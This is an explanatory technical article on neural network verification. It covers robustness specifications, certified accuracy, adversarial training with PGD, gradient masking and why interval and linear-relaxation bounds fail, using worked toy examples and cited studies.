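# Training neural networks for robustness and semantic properties, and whether it makes them easier to verify

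## What does it mean to certify a neural network?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically how a trained network behaves on every input in a given region. Testing cannot do this, because even a small region around one photograph contains far more variants than any computer could run. Researchers have applied verification tools to image classifiers, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, models of power grids and filters for chatbots. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, reports that on ordinarily trained networks the tools either run for a long time or return bounds too weak to prove anything. Some researchers therefore change how the networks are trained, hoping that more proofs will succeed.

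The proofs cover narrow properties, not correctness as a whole. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that a programmer can prove that a routine computes factorials because mathematics defines the factorial, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. People can still define particular behaviours they want from a network, such as still labelling a photograph of a dog "dog" after it is slightly brightened.

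### Scores, boundaries and nearby inputs

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. A classifier for handwritten digits takes in the brightness of 784 pixels and puts out ten scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. The network computes its output through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input x and computes max(0, 2x + 1), so x = 1 gives 3 and x = −1 gives 0.

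The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The network classifies an input correctly when the margin is positive. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, meaning the correct class ties with another class for the highest score.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that it crosses the boundary and gets the wrong class. To make "slightly" exact, researchers fix a distance ε and consider the ε-ball, which contains all inputs within ε of the original. They mostly measure distance by the maximum norm, which allows every pixel to change by up to ε independently of the others, so the "ball" is a cube with as many dimensions as the image has pixels. For small colour photographs, a typical ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

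### Specifications

A property that a verifier can work on has the form

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

or, in words, for every input x that satisfies P, the output f(x) satisfies Q. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P and whose output violates Q. For the one-neuron network above, "for every x between −1 and 1, the output is at most 3" is true. Replace the 3 by a 2 and the statement is false, with x = 0.9 as a counterexample, since the output there is 2.8.

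Local robustness is the simplest case in common use. P requires x to lie in the ε-ball around one image, and Q requires the correct class to have the highest score. The property holds exactly when the correct class's smallest margin over any other class, anywhere in the ball, is above zero.

Because the guarantee is local, a proof for one image covers only that image's ball. A guarantee for all the inputs the network will meet in use would be better, but in most cases nobody can define that set precisely, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Researchers usually test small regions around the images of a dataset instead, so they report results as percentages of tested regions.

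### What a verifier takes in and returns

Developers of verifiers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In its rules, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, set out, one instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool returns one of three verdicts: it has proved the property, it has found a counterexample, or the answer is unknown, typically because time ran out. (Readers of the original papers should watch the wording. Many tools search for a violation, so that "unsatisfiable" or "false" is the good news.)

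Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a property that is true. It typically computes a lower limit on the smallest margin in the ball. If that limit is positive, the image is certified. If it is negative, Li and colleagues note, either the image is not robust or the limit is too loose.

Incomplete tools exist because complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known complete method can take time exponential in the size of the network. Complete verifiers run with a time limit can therefore return "unknown" as well. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could certify.

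The main families of method differ in how they attack the problem:

- SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories") translate the network and the negated property into one logical formula over real numbers and look for values that make it true.
- Mixed-integer solvers describe the network by linear inequalities, with an on/off variable for each ReLU whose state is uncertain, and search for the worst case.
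- Bound propagation passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer; in the one-neuron example, limits of −1 and 1 on x become −1 and 3, and after the ReLU 0 and 3.
- Branch and bound splits the problem into parts, for example at x = −0.5, where the ReLU switches on, and bounds each part separately, until, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, every part is certified or one of them yields a counterexample.

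Modern tools combine these methods. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors and uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks.

Verifiers sometimes give wrong verdicts. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a proof is harder to check. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed test cases mathematically so that they knew the right answers in advance. Several verifiers reported counterexamples where none existed, often because of rounding tolerances when the ball almost touched the decision boundary. One popular tool produced false proofs because of a bug that its developers have since fixed. Because an error is much worse than a failure to decide, the competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict,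 none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong one.

### A count of 100 images

Suppose a researcher tests a network on 100 images with a fixed ε. The network classifies 90 correctly. The researcher then runs an attack, a program that searches the ε-ball around each of those 90 images for an adversarial example, and it succeeds on 30. Next, the researcher runs a complete verifier on the remaining 60, with a time limit for each. It proves that the network is robust on 45, finds counterexamples that the attack missed for 3, and times out on 12.

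| Outcome | Images | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified from the start | 10 | no |
| Attack finds an adversarial example | 30 | no |
| Verifier finds a counterexample | 3 | no |
| Verifier times out | 12 | not known |
| Verifier proves robustness | 45 | yes |

The attack accuracy is 60%. This is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no misclassified neighbour, and it can only overstate robustness. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a stronger attack causes more misclassifications and so gives a lower, more accurate figure. The certified accuracy is 45%, which can only understate robustness, assuming the tool is sound. The verifier also found counterexamples for three images that survived the attack, so the true figure lies between 45% and 57%.

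The certified share is the percentage of tested input regions on which a named verifier proves the required property within its time limit. Certified accuracy is the certified share when the property is that every input in the region gets the correct class. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls the certified share the "verification success rate" or "verifiability".

The score also depends on which images are counted. Dividing the 45 proofs by the 60 images that reached the verifier gives the same network a score of 75%. Competition benchmarks exclude more images. For one benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image network, the organisers removed the images on which an attack succeeded and those that a simple verifier could prove at once. The share proved on the remaining images is useful for ranking tools but doesn't show how robust the network is.

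Real counts have the same structure. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, both trained with the aim of making them certifiable. With ε = 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of the images for the standard network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version of the same network, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. These figures don't show which network is more robust, because some of the timeouts may be robust images. If all of them were, accuracy under the worst perturbation would be 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wider one. Timeouts left less uncertainty at ε = 8/255, where they came to about 1.3% for both networks.

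If someone retrains the network in the 100-image example and the verifier then proves 55 cases instead of 45, we can't tell from the count alone what improved.

Perhaps the property holds at more inputs because retraining has moved the decision boundary out of the balls around ten images on which the attack used to succeed, and the verifier confirms this. The network would then be more robust, and we would expect its accuracy under attack to rise too, to about 70%.

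All ten new proofs may also come from the 12 timeouts. Those images could have been robust all along, with a smallest margin safely above zero, while the verifier's lower limit on that margin was negative. If the new weights allow a tighter limit, the proofs can succeed even though the network behaves the same inside those balls and is no more robust there.

Alternatively, the initial bounds may be as loose as before, but the verifier needs fewer splits or gets through each one more quickly, so ten cases that used to exceed the time limit now finish within it. A faster processor or a longer limit would have had the same effect on the old network.

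The last two are hard to separate in practice, because tighter bounds also let branch and bound discard parts of the problem earlier, which shortens the search. For this reason, Troxell and colleagues measure several quantities separately, including the smallest margin found by random sampling, the gap between that margin and a crude lower limit, and the fraction of unstable ReLUs, meaning neurons whose input can be positive or negative within the region. Without any such measurement, or at least an attack accuracy, readers cannot tell what explains a reported certified share.

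The choice of verifier can also greatly change the share of images certified for the same network. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) tested a handwritten-digit network whose robust accuracy could be at most 48%. A slow verifier with tight bounds certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes. When they ran a faster, looser verifier first and used the slow one only on the remaining images, they certified 36% in 72 minutes. They attribute the looser verifier's contribution to the slow solver often failing to converge, and to a difference in how well the two methods suited the network's training.

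### Two senses of "semantic"

Robustness in an ε-ball is purely geometric, so its definition is the same whether the inputs represent pixels or airspeeds. Researchers call a property "semantic" when it depends on what the data mean, but they use the word for two different things.

In one sense, a semantic property is a logical requirement on what the inputs and outputs stand for. Cordeiro and colleagues call such properties domain-specific. Their example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn when another comes near. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the intruder, and scores five possible advisories. One requirement is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Albarghouthi gives another requirement, that if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and much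 slower than the aircraft, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500 (the lowest score wins). Engineers defined these input regions from their knowledge of flying, so P need not surround any recorded example and can cover much of the input space.

The other use concerns changes to an input that preserve its meaning. A film review should get the same label whether it calls the film "delightful" or "enjoyable". Casadio and colleagues work with questions that amount to "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot filter should recognise however the user phrases them. Verifiers work on numbers, so a language model first turns each sentence into a vector, called its embedding. The researchers then draw a box, which they call a semantic subspace, around the embeddings of a sentence and its reworded versions. P requires x to lie in the box, and Q requires the class to stay the same. The same idea applies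 to images, and one of the competition's benchmarks covers handwritten digits under shear, which slants the whole figure and can change many pixels at once without changing which digit it is.

The specification has the same form as before, but P now depends on a judgement about meaning, which can be wrong. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to reword a question in which the user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the other party is one. One rewording asked only whether the other party enjoys conversation. If a box includes that sentence, a successful proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it.

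## How does adversarial training change the decision boundary?

Adversarial training is one of the most successful ways to push a network's decision boundary away from its training examples. During training, an attack searches the ε-ball around each example for a damaging perturbation, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed example correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a fast one-step attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that most later work builds on.

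### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct label is y. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss at each example by the worst loss nearby:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

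E is the average over the data, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, here every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε. If the inner maximum is small enough for an example, no allowed perturbation can change the network's prediction on it.

For a network of realistic size nobody can compute that maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of training images, the loop runs as follows:

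1. Start at a random point in the cube around each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Change every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Move any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
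6. Update the weights so as to lower the loss at the points reached.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))), where Π is the projection. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8/255 and 7 steps of 2/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack from 2014, is the special case of a single step of size ε from the original image. Every step needs another pass through the network, so the computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of steps.

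Step 6 treats the perturbed image as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the inner maximum is exact, but a ReLU network is not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. The main support for the shortcut is that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

PGD returns one high-loss point in the ball, but others may have higher loss. To see how much higher, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this, the researchers conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better. A verifier must also rule out isolated points with far higher loss, which they concede may exist.

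In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) keep the same two nested problems and let the search region be a box of any proportions.

### A linear classifier

The effect on the boundary is easiest to see in a classifier with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, that computes w·x + b (each feature times its weight, summed, plus a constant) and answers with the sign of the result. Its margin is y(w·x + b). A perturbation δ changes the margin by the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. Under the maximum norm the attacker may choose each δᵢ separately between −ε and ε, and the worst choice makes each term equal to −ε|wᵢ|. Therefore

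worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose an input of class 1 has one feature of value 1 and 100 features of value 0.05, all the weights are 1, and b is 0. The margin is 1 + 5 = 6. With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers all 101 features by 0.1, which reduces the margin by 10.1, to −4.1. If training sets the weights of the 100 weak features to zero, the margin is only 1 before the attack but still 0.9 after it.

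A weak feature adds 0.05 to the margin but lets an attack subtract 0.1, so under attack the classifier is better off without it. The usual loss for such a classifier is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). On the clean input, the loss is 0.002 with all features and 0.31 with the strong one alone, so ordinary training keeps the weak features. On the attacked input, the loss is 4.12 with all features and 0.34 with the strong one alone, so adversarial training drops the weak features. In the maximum norm, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Dropping the weak features increases this distance from 6/101, or about 0.06, to 1, which moves the boundary from inside the cube to well outside it.

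Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told real images of threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. Under the sign attack at ε = 0.25, its error rate rose to 99%. They also noted that adversarial training subtracts the sum of absolute weights from the margin, whereas an older method adds that sum to the loss as a penalty. With adversarial training, the penalty therefore fades once an example is safely classified.

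For this classifier, the formula is a complete verifier, and bound propagation gives the same value. Because the bound was already exact before adversarial training, any increase in the share of inputs certified would come entirely from the property holding at more inputs.

### Distance and curvature in deep networks

Near a given image, a deep network is also approximately linear, with the gradient in place of w. How far from the image this approximation holds depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes.

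Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance to the boundary in two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially, using 100 test images that both classified correctly. For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the class, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. Length is straight-line distance, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Along the closest direction, a perturbation of length 0.25 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%, and the adversarially trained network's from 90.83% to 79.93%. At length 0.5, the radius used in adversarial training, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 65.4% for the adversarially trained one.

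The ordinary network's boundary was also close in many directions. A perturbation of length 0.5 along the tenth direction still reduced its accuracy to 0%, compared with 87.2% for the adversarially trained network. Changing the training method affected the distances far more than changing the architecture. On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues found the same pattern at larger distances. With perturbations of length 2, accuracy was 1.77% after ordinary training and 68.99% after adversarial training. An optimiser found these perturbations and may have missed shorter ones, so the measured distances are upper bounds on the true distances.

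Adversarial training also reduced curvature. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took a trained network and trained it for 20 more rounds on adversarial examples. They computed the curvature of the loss at 100 random test images, in all 3,072 directions of the input space, and found it much lower than before the extra training. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary itself at 50 images and also found it flatter.

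Curvature matters because the loss can climb faster than its slope at the image suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the class, g the length of the gradient and ν the largest curvature. The shortest perturbation that changes the class then has length at least

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

When c and g both equal 1, this limit is 1 for curvature close to zero, 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.33 for ν = 12. The limit is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In the paper's network, these two directions were fairly well aligned before the extra training (0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and closely aligned after it (0.90).

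Flatness might still be a by-product of robustness rather than a cause of it, so a training method called CURE aims to produce flatness directly. It runs no attack during training and instead penalises the change in the gradient between an image and a nearby point. The networks below were tested with a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
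|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| Smaller network, attacked images | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wider network, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wider network, attacked images | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Flattening the loss reproduced most, but not all, of the gain in accuracy under attack, which is good evidence that low curvature contributes to robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) later ran a stronger attack on the published networks and found a somewhat larger gap, with 37.57% accuracy for CURE and 44.54% for adversarial training.

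These findings seem to contradict two earlier ideas. One, suggested by Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) rejects that hypothesis, though it agrees that the sign attack is the strongest possible attack against a linear model under the maximum norm. The formula for the worst margin partly settles the matter. It shows that a linear function is fragile only when its total weight is large, so linearity alone does little to explain vulnerability.

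Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust boundary must be more complicated than an ordinary one because it has to pass around a whole cube surrounding each data point, instead of just the point. Their evidence was a drawing and the finding that small networks failed to learn when trained with PGD. This claim is compatible with the curvature measurements because it concerns the boundary as a whole, while the measurements cover the regions around individual images.

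### The cost in accuracy

The linear example also suggests why robust networks make more mistakes on clean images. Features that are individually weak can be very informative together, and adversarial training discards them. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training. On MNIST it fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%.

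In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that for some data the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. Their data has one strong feature that equals the label y (1 or −1) with probability p, and many weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Suppose p is 0.9, η is 0.3 and there are 100 weak features. The average of the weak features gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.6 can shift every weak feature so that its mean becomes −0.3y, and the average is then right about 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Its clean accuracy is nearly ten points lower than that of a classifier that averages the weak features.

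Tsipras and colleagues conclude that robust networks learn different features, and that these match human perception better. Paiton and colleagues saw a similar effect. When a perturbation made their robust network label a boat as a car, parts of the perturbed image looked like wheels.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes that the altered points in this construction are proper adversarial examples. If the strong feature of an input from class 1 happens to be wrong and the attacker also reverses the weak ones, all the evidence points to class −1, so −1 is the best available guess. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) calls the trade-off "not intrinsic" to image classification, based on measurements showing that images of different classes in benchmark datasets lie well apart. If they are more than 2ε apart, their ε-balls do not overlap, so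 some function classifies every ball correctly, although training may not find it.

A third reply is that the loss of accuracy shrinks with more training data. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, mention in passing that earlier work saw the loss disappear as the training set grew. More data could not help in the example constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, because the data distribution itself limits every classifier. It can help when an accurate and robust classifier exists but the network has seen too few examples to learn it. The separation between classes suggests that real image data are closer to this second case, but standard adversarial training alone does not find such a classifier on CIFAR-10, where it loses eight points of accuracy.

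### When the attack fails and the boundary stays close

PGD training works only if the attack is strong enough. Qin and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network against attacks with different numbers of steps and then tested it with a much stronger attack at ε = 8/255. They also measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction inside the ball:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

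| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Typical γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | about 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | about 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | about 0.1 |

Training with one or two steps had made the loss surface so jagged that its gradient no longer led to the adversarial examples, although they still existed. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

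For example, suppose the input is x = 0, ε = 1, and the margin falls from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 0.5, then climbs to 2 at x = 1. A one-step attack follows the slope and jumps to x = 1, where the margin is 2, so it finds no misclassification. An attack with steps of 0.25 reaches the misclassified point at x = 0.5 on its second step. The boundary at x = 0.25 is well inside the ball, but training on x = 1 does not move it.

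Catastrophic overfitting is a failure during one-step training in which accuracy against the one-step attack stays high while accuracy against a multi-step attack collapses. Mądry and colleagues had already seen that networks trained with FGSM at large ε had no robustness against PGD. At small ε, where the loss is often close to linear across the ball, FGSM found much the same points as PGD and was a reasonable substitute.

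Penalising γ itself prevents the collapse. Qin and colleagues prove that any perturbation in the ball changes the loss by at most |δ·∇L(x)| + γ, so a gentle slope and a small γ limit how much the loss can rise. With two attack steps and this penalty, a CIFAR-10 network kept an attack accuracy of 44.50%, compared with 0% for plain adversarial training with two steps. On ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, training with the penalty reached 47.0% attack accuracy at ε = 4/255 in 7 hours, while adversarial training with 30 steps reached 39.7% in 36 hours. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also links catastrophic overfitting to this departure from linearity and adds a similar penalty to one-step training.

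The inequality could certify an image as robust if γ had a proven upper bound. For example, if the clean loss is 0.1, the slope term at most 0.2 and γ at most 0.1, the loss throughout the ball is at most 0.4, which is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The correct class then keeps a probability above one half, so no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. Qin and colleagues estimate γ with a 50-step search, which can miss the maximum, so the inequality explains why the training works but does not prove that any particular image is robust.

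Gradient masking can also be partial. Qin and colleagues attacked a network with ordinary ReLUs, trained by standard adversarial training, and its accuracy was 56.32% under the weakest attack they tried and 46.89% under the strongest. A small gap between weak and strong attacks is some evidence against masking. So is finding that an attack that uses no gradients does no better than PGD, a check that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran on CURE.

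### Which changes should help a verifier?

A greater distance to the boundary should help every verifier, because no sound tool can prove robustness in a ball that the boundary crosses. In the comparison by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, ordinary training left 0.0% of the images correctly classified under attack at ε = 8/255, so even a perfect verifier could have certified practically none of them. Adversarial training raised this upper limit to 43.7% for the smaller network, though a verifier may certify fewer images than that.

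The case that lower curvature makes verification easier is weaker. If the margin is almost linear across the ball, a tight linear bound on it exists, but the verifier has to derive a bound from the weights, layer by layer, and can lose precision at every unstable ReLU. A network can be nearly linear overall even when many of its ReLUs switch on and off inside the ball, because their effects can cancel. The curvature measurements can't show whether this happens. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore had to compare gradients a finite distance apart, which smooths over the kinks between the pieces. Paiton and colleagues avoided kinks by replacing the ReLU with a smooth function.

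A small gradient at the image is also weak evidence that a network is robust or easy to verify. In the linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector, which alone determines the verifier's bound. But in a deep network, a small gradient can result from large weights that cancel, and a verifier that bounds each neuron separately does not account for the cancellation. Small gradients can also mask adversarial examples, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn.

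Gradient masking raises accuracy under a weak attack but doesn't change the share of inputs that can be certified as robust, because the robustness property is still false on the inputs where the attack now fails. A complete verifier with enough time would find the counterexamples that the attack missed.

Two side effects of adversarial training work against certification. A misclassified image cannot count towards certified accuracy, so the fall in clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% lowers the maximum certified accuracy by about eight percentage points. Robust training also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, and for CIFAR-10 the team made the layers ten times wider. Wider layers give a verifier more neurons to bound and more cases to check.

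## Why do verifiers fail on networks that are in fact robust?

A proof can fail on a robust network because the limits that the verifier calculates from the weights can be much wider than the range the outputs really cover. Two hidden neurons are enough to show the problem. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5,

where one neuron, a, computes the first ReLU and a separate neuron, b, computes the second. The verifier has to prove that y is always above 0. This is true, because a and b are always equal and y is always 0.5.

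### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method from the earlier one-neuron example, computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. In the toy network, x lies between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1. These limits allow a − b to be as low as 0 − 1 = −1, which puts the lower limit on y at −0.5, and the proof fails. No value of x gives both a = 0 and b = 1, but the intervals don't capture the fact that both neurons receive the same x.

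The general rule shows where the error comes from. Describe the limits on a layer's inputs by a centre c and a radius r, which is half the distance between the limits. A linear layer with weights W and constants k turns them into

centre Wc + k, radius |W|r,

where |W| means the weights with their minus signs removed. Without the signs, effects that would cancel in the network add up in the bound. The error then carries over into the next layer. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give an example of a small classifier whose margin never falls below 0.3 in the tested region, while the interval limit on the margin is −0.6.

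### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation bounds each ReLU by straight lines instead of two fixed numbers, so the bounds still depend on x. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. Then

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The three lines form a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU. At z = 0 the triangle's height is −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 when l = −1 and u = 1 but 0.09 when l = −0.1 and u = 1. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and the relaxation is exact.

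In the toy network, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. To find a lower limit on y, the verifier uses the lower lines for a, which enters with a plus sign, and the upper line for b, which enters with a minus:

y ≥ max(0, x) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = |x|/2.

The smallest value of |x|/2 is 0, at x = 0. That improves on −0.5, but the proof still fails because the property requires y > 0. At x = 0, the triangle allows a = 0 together with b = 0.5, although both are really 0.

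Finding the best limit that the triangles allow requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Faster tools keep only one lower line for each ReLU, s·z with a slope s between 0 and 1. They substitute these lines backwards through the layers until a linear function of the input bounds the output. The smallest value of this function over the ε-ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, as for the linear classifier in the previous section.

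For the toy network this gives y ≥ (s − 0.5)x. A slope of s = 0.5 gives a lower limit of 0, while a slope of 0 or 1 gives −0.5, which is no better than intervals. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that several well-known verifiers fit this scheme and differ in how they choose the slope.

Loose limits in one layer can also make stable neurons in the next layer look unstable. Suppose a third neuron computes ReLU(y), where y is always 0.5, so the neuron never switches off. Intervals only show that y lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so an interval-based verifier has to treat this neuron as unstable too. The triangles show that y lies between 0 and 1, which is enough to prove the neuron stable.

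### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the inputs into two cases, those that switch an unstable ReLU on and those that switch it off. The verifier closes a case once its lower limit is above 0, and splits the other cases again.

The verifier needs to split the toy network's input range only once, on the sign of x. When x is at most 0, both neurons output 0, so y = 0.5. When x is at least 0, both neurons output x. Linear bounds keep x as a symbol, so y = x − x + 0.5 = 0.5, which proves the property.

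Intervals still fail in the positive case, where they again allow a = 0 and b = 1. They succeed only on pieces of the input range narrower than 0.5, so a verifier that keeps halving needs four pieces between 0 and 1. With the negative half, that makes five cases instead of two.

With enough splits, the method is complete, because once a case fixes every ReLU as on or off, the network is linear there and a linear program finds the exact minimum. But each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. Ten unstable ReLUs allow 1,024 combinations, and 20 allow more than a million. Some combinations are impossible or nearly so, such as "a on, b off" in the toy network, which can only occur at x = 0, but the verifier still has to do some work to exclude them.

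Mao and colleagues report that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and ε-balls typical of research on certified training. In a network with 10,000 neurons, that would still be 100 unstable ReLUs, with about 10³⁰ combinations of active and inactive states. Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations by proving cases before every unstable ReLU is fixed. For example, if a verifier proves a case after fixing three of 20 unstable ReLUs, it can skip the 131,072 combinations of the other 17.

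Early closing doesn't help on every network, since the verification problem is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. Their solver, Reluplex, could take several hours to find the smallest adversarial perturbation of one input to a 300-neuron network, according to Salman and colleagues. Verifiers have become much more efficient since then, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that difficult properties often still can't be verified within a reasonable computing budget.

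### The same function with different bounds

Adding 2 to the input of both neurons gives y = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 2) + 0.5, which is still always 0.5. Both inputs now lie between 1 and 3, so both neurons are stable and always on, and linear bounds become exact without splitting. Interval bounds get worse, because they allow a and b to vary independently between 1 and 3, so the bounds on their difference are −2 and 2. Subtracting 2 instead switches both neurons off for every x, which makes both methods exact.

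| Input to both neurons | True y | Interval bounds on y | Best linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 |
| x + 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 |
| x − 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three networks compute the same function, so they have the same accuracy, decision boundary and response to any attack. Only the proofs differ, and which network is easier to verify depends on the verifier. Linear methods lose precision at unstable ReLUs, while interval methods lose it wherever the network relies on cancellation, even if every neuron is stable. A training method that stabilises ReLUs may therefore greatly help a linear or complete verifier but not an interval-based one.

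*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a similar pair of networks. Both compute the same function, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. On that range, the interval bounds are 0 to 1.5 for one network and 0 to 1, which is exact, for the other.

### Propagation tightness

Mao and colleagues measure how much precision is lost by using intervals in a given network. Their measure, propagation tightness, is the width of the narrowest interval containing an output's true values, divided by the width of the interval that layer-by-layer propagation gives. A tightness of 1 means the interval bounds are exact, and a value near 0 means they are almost useless.

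For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the true radius comes from |W₂W₁| and the interval radius from |W₂||W₁|. In the toy network with 2 added, the two paths from x to y contribute 1 and −1. The true radius is |1 − 1| = 0, the interval radius is 1 + 1 = 2, and the tightness is 0. If b entered with a plus sign, both radii would be 2 and the tightness 1.

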